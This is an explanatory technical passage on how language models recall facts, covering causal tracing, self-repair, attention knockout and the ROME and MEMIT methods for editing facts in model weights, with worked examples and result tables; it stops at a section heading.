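In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact through a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They removed one layer's attention or MLP output at the final token by replacing it with its output on other prompts. They then compared how much the logit of the model's top answer fell with how much the layer had been adding to it directly. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers would also lose an input they relied on, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

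Two changes in later layers compensated for the removed layer. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. MLPs in the late layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less once the attention layer that had been raising it was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that had been adding 1.0 to the logit would seem to add only 0.3. At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers' contributions changed.

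Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads too, in several families of models and on general text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the way a transformer rescales the final hidden state by its size before computing its prediction. Removing a head tends to make this vector smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains.

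Because of self-repair, a small loss after removing a component is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter. Traces are less exposed to this problem because they restore activations. If two components can each supply the answer, restoring either one recovers it, so both get high scores. But both scores count the same recovery, so they can't be read as shares of a total. McGrath and colleagues removed layers at the final token, where the model makes its prediction, so their 70% figure is a poor guide to how much a model compensates for a disturbed MLP at the last subject token.

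Layers can counteract one another even when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. In such a model, restoring one layer's output would put back some of what the next layer normally cancels, which is another reason to expect single-layer and multi-layer traces to differ. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain the results for GPT-2 XL.

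### The same fact in other words

If a trace finds the layer where a fact is stored, rephrasing the prompt shouldn't move it much. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a paper about a tool for tracing and editing facts, tried this on GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | Paris | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | Paris | 12 |
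| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | Paris | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | Seattle | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | Seattle | 14 |
| "In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of" | Seattle | 14 |

These examples cover only six prompts about two facts. Benz and colleagues mention similar patterns for other facts but give no figures for them, and they present the exercise as a way to generate hypotheses. They also note that the results tended to fall in the same region of the model. Layers 12 to 20 lie within the broad early site that Meng and colleagues described, so the examples don't contradict the claim about middle layers, but they suggest that a trace of one prompt can't identify a single layer as the location of a fact.

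The average over many facts is much steadier. Meng and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for their 1,000 traces, which clearly separate the peaks from their surroundings. But the intervals describe the uncertainty in the average for one way of tracing. They don't show whether the peak for a particular fact would stay in place under another wording, which someone who wants to edit the Eiffel Tower's location needs to know about that fact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends checking any patching result by repeating it on a fresh set of phrasings, removing the component, and patching unrelated states as a control.

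Two of the prompts start with "The Eiffel Tower". Tokens can't attend to later ones, so GPT-2 XL computes the same vectors for the name in both, yet one prompt traced to layer 16 and the other to layer 20. If both peaks fall on the subject's name, as their depth suggests, the difference can't come from how the model processed the name in the clean run. Some of it may be chance, since every trace uses random noise. The rest must come from the words after the name and from how the model uses the subject's information when processing them.

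## How does the model get from the subject to the answer?

Causal tracing shows that a state at the last subject token can bring back the right answer. It doesn't show what that state contains, or how its contents reach the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined both questions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. Their running example is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

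### Blocking attention

Only attention can carry information about Beats Music to the position of "by", where the model predicts the next word. Geva and colleagues cut the attention connections between chosen positions, a method they call attention knockout.

An attention head gives each position a score, adds a mask to the scores, and converts the results into weights that sum to 1, using the same formula that turns logits into probabilities. The mask is zero for positions that the head may attend to and minus infinity for later positions, whose weights therefore become zero. To stop position r from attending to an earlier position c, the researcher sets the mask entry

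M(r, c) = −∞

for every head in the layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at "by" puts 50% of its attention on "Music", 30% on "owned" and 20% on "by" itself. After the researcher blocks "Music", the weights are 0%, 60% and 40%. Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information that can't cross in one layer may still cross in the next.

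Causal tracing tests whether a restored state is sufficient for the answer, while knockout tests whether a route is necessary.

Blocking the last position from attending to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, for example from 0.50 to 0.20. The largest drops came in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

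Part of the 60% drop has little to do with the subject. In GPT-style models, blocking attention to the first token of a prompt harms the prediction a lot whatever the token is, and that token is sometimes part of the subject. When Geva and colleagues did not block attention to the first token, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%, and the subject and relation still had separate peaks.

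They also blocked all of the subject's positions except one. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived if the open position was the last subject token. If the open position was an earlier subject token, the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This result, from a different kind of intervention, agrees with the early site in the traces.

Knockout can miss information that has already leaked to another position. The state at "owned" may already contain information about Beats Music from a lower layer, and blocking "Music" in higher layers doesn't remove it. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this and blocked several layers at once partly to reduce it. Leakage probably makes the drops too small, so it isn't a reason to doubt the connections that turned out to matter.

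### What the last subject token contains

To read a hidden state, Geva and colleagues projected it to the vocabulary. They multiplied it by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into token scores, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the state at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL gives lists that include these tokens:

| Layer | Some of the top tokens |
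|---|---|
| 25 | Jr, Sr, era, senior, Clarence, Junior |
| 35 | Hockey, NHL, Rangers, Canucks, Montreal, Oilers |
| 40 | NHL, Hockey, Canucks, retired, Toronto, Oilers |

The tokens at layer 25 would suit almost any man's name, while the later ones suit this man in particular. The lists also contain odd entries. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the tokens at layer 40 include "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

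Geva and colleagues measured this pattern with the attributes rate, the share of a state's top 50 tokens that appear in a set of candidate tokens for the subject. To build each set, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, split them into tokens, and removed common words and short fragments. This left about 1,150 candidates per subject for GPT-2 XL. At the last subject token, the attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions they measured. The embeddings of the tokens in the subject's name can't account for this, because even the best token in each name reached only 19.3% on average in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

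To find out what adds the attributes, they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at the last subject token to zero and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the early MLPs reduced the rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. Zeroing gives later layers unusual inputs, which could itself lower the rate, but that applies to attention as well as to MLPs.

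Tracing left open whether the MLPs only identify the entity or also add its properties. These results favour the second view, with two reservations. First, the attributes rate measures association rather than knowledge, since a paragraph about Sukarno may mention Thailand. Second, projection is only approximate, especially in the lower layers, where a state may hold information in a form that the output matrix doesn't reveal. Geva and colleagues think this error is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

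### Picking out one attribute

The model computes the state at the end of "Beats Music" before it reaches the relation in the prompt, so some later step has to select the owner.

Geva and colleagues looked at the last position for the step that extracts the answer. They projected each layer's attention output onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. They ran the same check on the MLP outputs. They call a match an extraction event.

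| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts where attention names the answer in at least one layer | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Prompts where an MLP names the answer in at least one layer | 31.3% | 41% |
| Attention's extraction events where some head's weights map the subject to the answer | 30.2% | 39.3% |

Extraction depends on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the extraction rate fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject, and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to everything else.

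The heads also do more than copy from the subject state. In the extraction events, the answer ranked first in the attention output, but its average rank in the projected subject state was about 1,000th out of roughly 50,000 tokens. The attributes rate can therefore miss the attribute that the prompt asks for, because it counts only the top 50 tokens.

Another experiment by Geva and colleagues connects the two stages. They gave the attention layers an early version of the subject's states instead of the enriched one, which made extraction up to 50% less frequent. Doing the same with the other tokens' states had a weaker effect, so the subject's later processing contributes to the answer.

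The last row of the table concerns weights. A head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix W, which combines its value and output weights. With the embedding matrix E, researchers can calculate

G = Eᵀ · W · E

without running a prompt. Each row of G lists how strongly the head would promote every token in the vocabulary if it read one particular token. Geva and colleagues counted a mapping if the answer was among the ten highest entries for any token of the subject's name. For example, one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple". The mappings involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and their weights link hundreds of pairs, such as "Finnish" with "Finland".

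Some of these mappings look more like guesses based on a name than facts about the person. For Philippus van Limborch, the head maps "van" to "Amsterdam", which could be right for many people with Dutch names. The calculation also uses raw token embeddings, whereas the heads in the running model read enriched states. Geva and colleagues also didn't change the weights to see whether the answers changed. Their evidence that attention weights store facts is therefore weaker than their evidence that attention delivers the answer.

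### "Beats Music is owned by" in three steps

Geva and colleagues combine these results into a mechanism with three steps:

1. Enrichment. While the model processes the name, the lower and middle MLPs add associations to the state at its last token. In GPT-2 XL, one of the dominant contributions comes from a single value vector in layer 20, which promotes "Technology", "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud".
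2. Passing on the relation. Attention carries information about "owned" to the position of "by". A gradient analysis of this prompt suggests that "owned" matters for the answer only in the first few layers, while the subject stays relevant until deep in the network.
3. Extraction. Heads in the upper layers read the enriched state from the position of "by". What they extract depends on the relation already present there, and their output promotes "Apple".

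Much of this fits the localised factual association hypothesis, but the two accounts differ on where the facts are stored. Meng and colleagues place them in the middle-layer MLPs, while Geva and colleagues found that much of the processing happens in the early MLPs and that some associations are also stored in the weights of attention heads. If Geva and colleagues are right, changing one middle-layer MLP alters only one of the steps that produce "Apple".

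### One kind of fact up close

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the much narrower task of naming the sport an athlete plays. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For each athlete, the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

The researchers replaced parts of the model with simpler calculations and checked how often it still picked the right sport. One attention head in layer 16 did most of the extraction of the sport. When they replaced all processing at the final name token from layer 16 onwards with a calculation based on this head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The same calculation could also read the sport from earlier layers, with about 90% accuracy by layer 6.

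The lookup worked almost as well when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, and it still worked when the researchers replaced attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their average. With both simplifications, accuracy was 85% at layer 6 and reached 94% when they included more layers. They concluded that attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name, and that the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then look up the sport.

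This agrees with Geva and colleagues that the lower MLPs are important. It also fits Meng and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-J and GPT-NeoX gather a name's tokens within one or two layers, since Pythia does so here.

The team also tried to work out how the neurons in those five MLPs perform the lookup, but largely failed. They could not assign it to particular neurons or to a single layer. A task with one relation and three answers is about as simple as factual recall gets, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find a fact in one row of a weight matrix.

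### Several mechanisms that add up

In the three-step account, the relation determines what the heads extract. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that much of the extraction in Pythia 2.8B does not depend on the relation. They calculated how much each head adds directly to each token's logit, and divided that amount among the tokens the head read from.

They describe four kinds of contribution. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", these are:

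| Component | Reads mainly from | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The Colosseum | Properties of the building, such as Italy and Rome |
| Relation heads | is in the country of | Many countries, such as Italy and Spain |
| Mixed heads | Both | Italy in particular, along with other countries |
| MLPs at the last token | Not determined | Many countries |

Subject heads often promote attributes of the subject that are irrelevant to the question. For example, after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote much the same countries for every subject. The model answers "Italy" because every group promotes it, while "Rome" and "Spain" each get less support.

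Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components contribute to the right answer independently, their outputs differ in kind, and together they favour the right answer even where single components don't. Their example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6, using two circuits that don't test for this directly. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, the other adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. The model answers yes if the total is positive, as it is for 12 (0.5) but not for 9 (−0.5) or 7 (−1.5).

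Damaging the subject in causal tracing therefore removes only some of the support for the answer, because relation heads still promote the right kind of word. Restoring the subject's state then adds to the support that remained. These findings come from a small, hand-written dataset, and early results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for networks of components that work together instead of classifying heads one by one. They treated GPT-2 Medium as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs, the input and the output. For each type of fact, they removed the connections one at a time and left a connection out if removing it hardly lowered the log-probability of the right answer. The remaining connections form a circuit, usually less than 10% of the original graph.

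Yao and colleagues' circuits ranked the right answer among their top ten tokens 73% of the time on the facts used to build them, compared with 98% for the full model. On other facts of the same types, the circuits scored 47% and the full model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. The results on these new facts varied widely by type. Using the circuit instead of the full model raised the score from 16% to 36% for the countries of landmarks, but lowered it from 93% to 13% for the colours inside fruits. Yao and colleagues suggest that the improvements come from removing noise. But a circuit that outperforms the model can't be a faithful copy of what the model does, so these scores are better evidence that a small circuit can recall facts than that the model normally relies on it.

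In their example, "The official language of France is", one head in layer 14 reads the relation and promotes words like "language". Another head reads "France", and its output already contains "French". Shortly afterwards, an MLP makes "French" the top token. The answer's rank at the last position improves gradually through the early and middle layers, whereas Geva and colleagues describe the answer being extracted late.

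### Newer models

The order of relation and subject also holds in more recent models. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) replaced the hidden state at the last token of one prompt with the state from another. Suppose the original prompt asks for the capital of France. If a state from a prompt about the language of France changes the answer to "French", this shows that the state controls the relation. If a state from a prompt about the capital of Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo", this shows that the state controls the specific answer. The table gives the first layer at which each kind of replacement worked more than 40% of the time, in two tested layers in a row.

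| Model | Total layers | Relation | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

Replacing the state at "France" itself worked 90% to 100% of the time in early and middle layers, and almost never in late ones. The early success is expected, because replacing the state there is close to replacing the word. The late failure is more informative because it shows when the last position has finished reading from the subject. The prompts were short and simple, and some concerned past tenses and plurals instead of facts.

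In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) found further signs that the relation travels separately from the subject. In Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, they trained a probe on what each attention head adds just before the object. It picked the right relation out of five about 90% of the time. When they kept only what the heads read from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%. Like other probe results, these are only correlations.

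Other results complicate the role of the last subject token and its MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on early attention than on MLPs. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) covers facts that change over time, where the prompt has to name a year. In four open-weight models, some of the information about the year passed through the last subject token, and some went directly to the last position, where MLPs turned it into a preference for the right answer. On most prompts, the models used both routes, and the contributions of the two routes added up.

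Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how much processing the subject needs. They stopped updating the subject's states after a given layer and looked for the earliest cutoff that still let the model give the right answer. Across 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, the average cutoff was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

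They then looked for the smallest set of layers that could do this, giving all the other layers input states from a different subject. Most facts needed several layers, and the set had a gap of at least one layer for 33.1% of facts in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen. In Llama, the state after the last necessary layer was enough to produce the answer in only 55.5% of cases. In the rest, later tokens also needed information from the subject's earlier states.

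When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into higher layers, they found a different working set for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives ended on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen, far above the layers the models normally need. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models ever use these alternatives without intervention, or whether they are left over from training.

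## How does ROME edit a fact at the traced site?

Meng and colleagues tested whether the middle-layer MLPs store facts in their weights by trying to write a new fact into one of them. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only one weight matrix. In GPT-2 XL they edited layer 18, which they describe as the centre of the MLPs' effect in the traces.

### A weight matrix as a memory

ROME edits the MLP's second weight matrix, W, which maps a key k (the vector of coefficients) to a value v = Wk. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key should represent the building, and the layer adds the value to the residual stream.

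A matrix that returns stored values for stored keys is called a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. For a key k of length 1 and a value v, the matrix v · kᵀ returns v when multiplied by k. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. Adding several such matrices stores several pairs, and retrieval is exact if the keys are at right angles to each other. If the keys overlap, each retrieval also picks up parts of the other values, and at best the total error can be kept small.

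Let the columns of K be all the old keys and the columns of V their values. The W with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖², satisfies

W · K · Kᵀ = V · Kᵀ

Meng and colleagues assume that training has left W at this optimum. They can't check this directly, because nobody has a list of the pairs a model has stored. But the edit requires only the product C = K · Kᵀ, which measures how large the old keys' components are in each direction. C is proportional to the covariance of the keys, calculated without subtracting their mean. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The sample covers ordinary words as well as names.

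### Choosing the key and the value

The first step is to find a key for the subject. The state at "le" depends on any text that comes before "The Space Needle", so ROME averages over several contexts:

kₑ = (1/N) · Σ k(xⱼ + s)

Here, s is the subject, xⱼ is a short random text generated by the model, N is the number of such texts, and k(xⱼ + s) is the key at the last subject token when the model processes xⱼ followed by s. Meng and colleagues used 20 texts of five or ten tokens. Without these texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1, while longer or additional texts made almost no difference.

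The key represents only the subject, so the value has to encode both the relation and the new object. ROME finds it by trial and adjustment. It replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a candidate vector z, measures how well the model then behaves, and improves z by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves z in the direction that lowers a loss. No weights change during this search. The loss has two parts:

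L(z) = average of −log P(new object | xⱼ + prompt) + KL divergence for "[subject] is a"

The first part is small when the model gives the new object a high probability. It is 0.69 when the probability of "Paris" is 50%, and 0.05 when the probability is 95%. ROME uses the random texts again here so that the value works in different contexts.

The second part penalizes changing what kind of thing the subject is. It compares the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" with z (Q) and without z (P), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of Q · log(Q/P) over all tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unedited model gives "tower" 60% and "landmark" 40%. The divergence is 0.02 if z changes these to 50% each, and 0.55 if z changes them to 10% and 90%. The search ends after 20 steps, or earlier if the loss reaches 0.05, and the final z becomes the value vₑ.

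The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift.

### Inserting the pair

The third step looks for a new matrix W′ that returns vₑ for kₑ and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′kₑ = vₑ

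Meng and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard technique for minimising something under a constraint. It introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

W′ · C = V · Kᵀ + Λ · kₑᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the old optimum, W · C = V · Kᵀ, leaves (W′ − W) · C = Λ · kₑᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C then gives the edit:

W′ = W + Λ · (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ

The constraint determines Λ:

Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

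The numerator is the difference between the value the edit requires and the value the matrix returns now. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the edited matrix returns exactly the new value. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is named for the added matrix, which has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of the vector Λ.

The formula also shows what happens to any other key k. Its value moves in the same direction as the edited one, by this fraction of the distance:

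(kₑᵀ · C⁻¹ · k) / (kₑᵀ · C⁻¹ · kₑ)

The fraction is 1 for the edited key. For another subject, it depends on how much that subject's key overlaps with the edited one, after C⁻¹ has reduced the weight of directions that are common among the old keys.

### An edit in two dimensions

In a small example, W is the identity matrix, so every key returns itself as its value. C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, which means the old keys lie much more along the direction (1, 0) than along (0, 1). The edit should make the key (1, 1) return (0, 2).

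1. C⁻¹kₑ divides the two entries of the key by 4 and 1, giving (0.25, 1).
2. The matrix now returns (1, 1), so the difference is (0, 2) − (1, 1) = (−1, 1).
3. The denominator is 0.25 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 1.25, so Λ = (−0.8, 0.8).
4. The added matrix is Λ · (0.25, 1), or [[−0.2, −0.8], [0.2, 0.8]] when written row by row.

The new matrix is

W′ = [[0.8, −0.8], [0.2, 1.8]]

The table shows what it returns for four keys.

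| Key | Old value | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 0), used a lot | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| (0, 1), used less | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 1.8) | (−0.8, 0.8) |
| (4, −1) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | none |

The edit changes the less-used direction four times as much as the heavily used one. An edit computed without C would have changed both by (−0.5, 0.5) and raised the total squared error over the old keys by 2.5 instead of 1.6.

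### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records, restoring GPT-2 XL's original weights between edits. They compared it with fine-tuning one MLP layer, and with constrained fine-tuning, which also limits how far any single weight can move. They also compared it with MEND, which trains a second network to predict suitable weight changes, and Knowledge Neurons, which uses gradients to select a few neurons and then modifies their weights.

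| Method | Overall score | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain fine-tuning generalised to paraphrases but changed most of the neighbours, while constrained fine-tuning spared most neighbours but often failed on paraphrases. ROME did well on both, and its score for neighbours was only 2.7 points below the unedited model's. On 2,000 records in GPT-J, ROME scored 91.5 overall, compared with 68.7 for constrained fine-tuning.

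The scores in the table don't measure how much more probable one object is than the other. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability was higher than the original object's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the prompt used for the edit, but by 62.7 points on paraphrases. The edit therefore also works on other wordings, but less strongly.

The edits also affected the text the model generated freely. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL placed it near Loch Lomond, which no prompt in the edit had mentioned. In a small study, 15 volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, covering 50 edited facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

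These tests provide little evidence about how an edit affects the subject's other properties. ROME replaces the layer's output for "Space Needle" regardless of the question, so an edit to its location could also change the model's answer about its architect. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects, so they don't test for this. Only the KL penalty protects the model's other information about the Space Needle.

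The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the editing method. Meng and colleagues chose the layer for each fine-tuning method by testing different layers on 50 records. In GPT-2 XL, they chose layer 1 for plain fine-tuning and layer 0 for the constrained version, both far from the peak in the traces. The best layer may therefore depend on the editing method as well as on the fact.

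### A sweep over layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues tested whether ROME works best where the traces are strongest by repeating the edits in GPT-2 XL, varying the layer they edited and the token at which ROME collects the key. Edits were most successful at the last subject token, where both generalisation and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was best at layer 18. Earlier and later tokens gave poor generalisation, poor specificity or both.

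Meng and colleagues conclude that this match confirms the trace and that they have correctly identified where and how the model stores factual associations.

Meng and colleagues also tried editing attention, applying constrained fine-tuning to the attention weights of layer 33, near the centre of attention's effect at the end of the prompt. After they used this method to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model could complete the sentence used for the edit, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described the tower as a symbol of France. The model edited with ROME described it as the symbol of Rome. Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that the MLPs recall facts while late attention selects words. But the two edits also used different methods, so location may not be the only reason the results differed.

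The sweep has two weaknesses as a test of the trace. First, it compares averages over many facts. Suppose half the facts had their strongest trace at layer 14 and their best edit at layer 20, and the other half had the reverse. Both average curves would cover the same layers, even though the strongest trace was at the wrong layer for every fact. Only a fact-by-fact comparison can rule this out, and when Hase and colleagues made one, they found almost no relation between where the trace was strongest and where editing worked best.

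The second weakness is that ROME optimises a new value for whichever layer it edits. At layer 10, it looks for a vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris", and it does the same at layer 18. A successful edit therefore shows that the model can use new information added at that layer, but not that the old information came from there.

The peak could also plausibly come from how ROME matches the subject, regardless of where the model stored the old fact. A useful key has to be the same whenever the prompt mentions the subject, and different for other subjects. The key at "Space" could also match "Space Shuttle", while the key at "downtown" would change with the wording. In the first layers, the state at "le" may not yet combine the whole name, and by the last layers, attention has already copied most of the relevant information from that position. An editor that matches on the subject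 should therefore work best at the last subject token in the middle layers.

ROME can also work well at a wide range of sites. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied it to Mamba, a language model without attention or MLPs. They got high scores across a range of early and middle layers, and with each of three weight matrices.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

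ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues developed MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) to insert thousands at once. MEMIT edits a range of layers rather than a single best one.

The range covers the layers where the test with frozen MLPs showed the largest difference, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, the edited layers were 6 to 10.

For each fact, MEMIT first finds a target for the hidden state at the last subject token after the top layer of the range, again by gradient descent. It then works upwards through the range. At layer l, it asks the MLP to supply

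(target − current state at the top layer) / (L − l + 1)

where L is the top layer. In GPT-J, layer 3 has to supply a sixth of the missing vector, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 has to supply the rest. If every layer did exactly this, each would contribute a sixth. In practice, changing one layer also changes the inputs of the next, so MEMIT runs the model again after each layer and measures what is still missing. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues spread the edit in this way because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust.

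Within each layer, MEMIT inserts all the facts at once. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the differences between the values they need and the values they return now, the change to the matrix is

R · K₁ᵀ · (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of k · kᵀ over a sample of old keys, multiplied by a factor (15,000 in GPT-J) that sets the weight of the old pairs. MEMIT's formula balances the old pairs against the new ones, whereas ROME forces the new pair to fit exactly. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to C, MEMIT's formula would move the value of (1, 1) only five ninths of the way to (0, 2), but it would disturb (1, 0) about half as much as ROME did.

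The table shows results for 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J. ROME applied the edits one after another, while the other two methods applied them together.

| Method | Overall score | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

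ROME's scores match those expected from choosing at random between the old and new objects. ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and got worse from 32 onwards. For small numbers of edits, it generalised better than MEMIT, probably because it fits the new pair exactly.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried editing five sets of MLP layers. Four were in the region the traces had highlighted, and among these, editing more layers gave better results. The fifth set contained late layers and did much worse, as did edits to attention. The researchers take these results as confirmation of the causal analysis. The results support editing early or middle MLPs rather than late ones, but a single set outside the region can't show how precisely the trace identifies the best layers.

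### One direction only

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. MEMIT has the same limit.

This happens because ROME stores the new value under the key for "Space Needle". A question about landmarks in Paris doesn't contain that name, so it produces a different key and the edit has little effect. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the problem as an update fitted to one key that the reverse question does not activate.

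Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, tested whether edits made with nine methods, including ROME and MEMIT, also hold in reverse. One of their edits makes Paris the capital of England instead of France, and the reverse test is to name the capital of England. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit, a later method of the same family, gave the new answer for 98.45% of edits in the forward direction but only 0.88% in reverse. The test is demanding because it only uses cases where the model already answered the reverse question correctly, here with London. But most methods didn't even make the new answer more probable, so competition from the old answer can't be the whole explanation. A method that puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights gave the new answer in reverse for 51.78% of edits.

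*The Reversal Curse* (2023), a paper on the same failure in ordinary training, cites ROME's one-way edits as a sign that models may store a fact differently depending on its direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) complicates this view. It reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, but that across 13 models, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the answer was among several options. The reverse link therefore seems to exist for facts learned in training, but to be harder to recall. A ROME edit doesn't train the model on the reverse statement, so these results don't show that an edit creates the reverse link.

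### Damage from repeated edits

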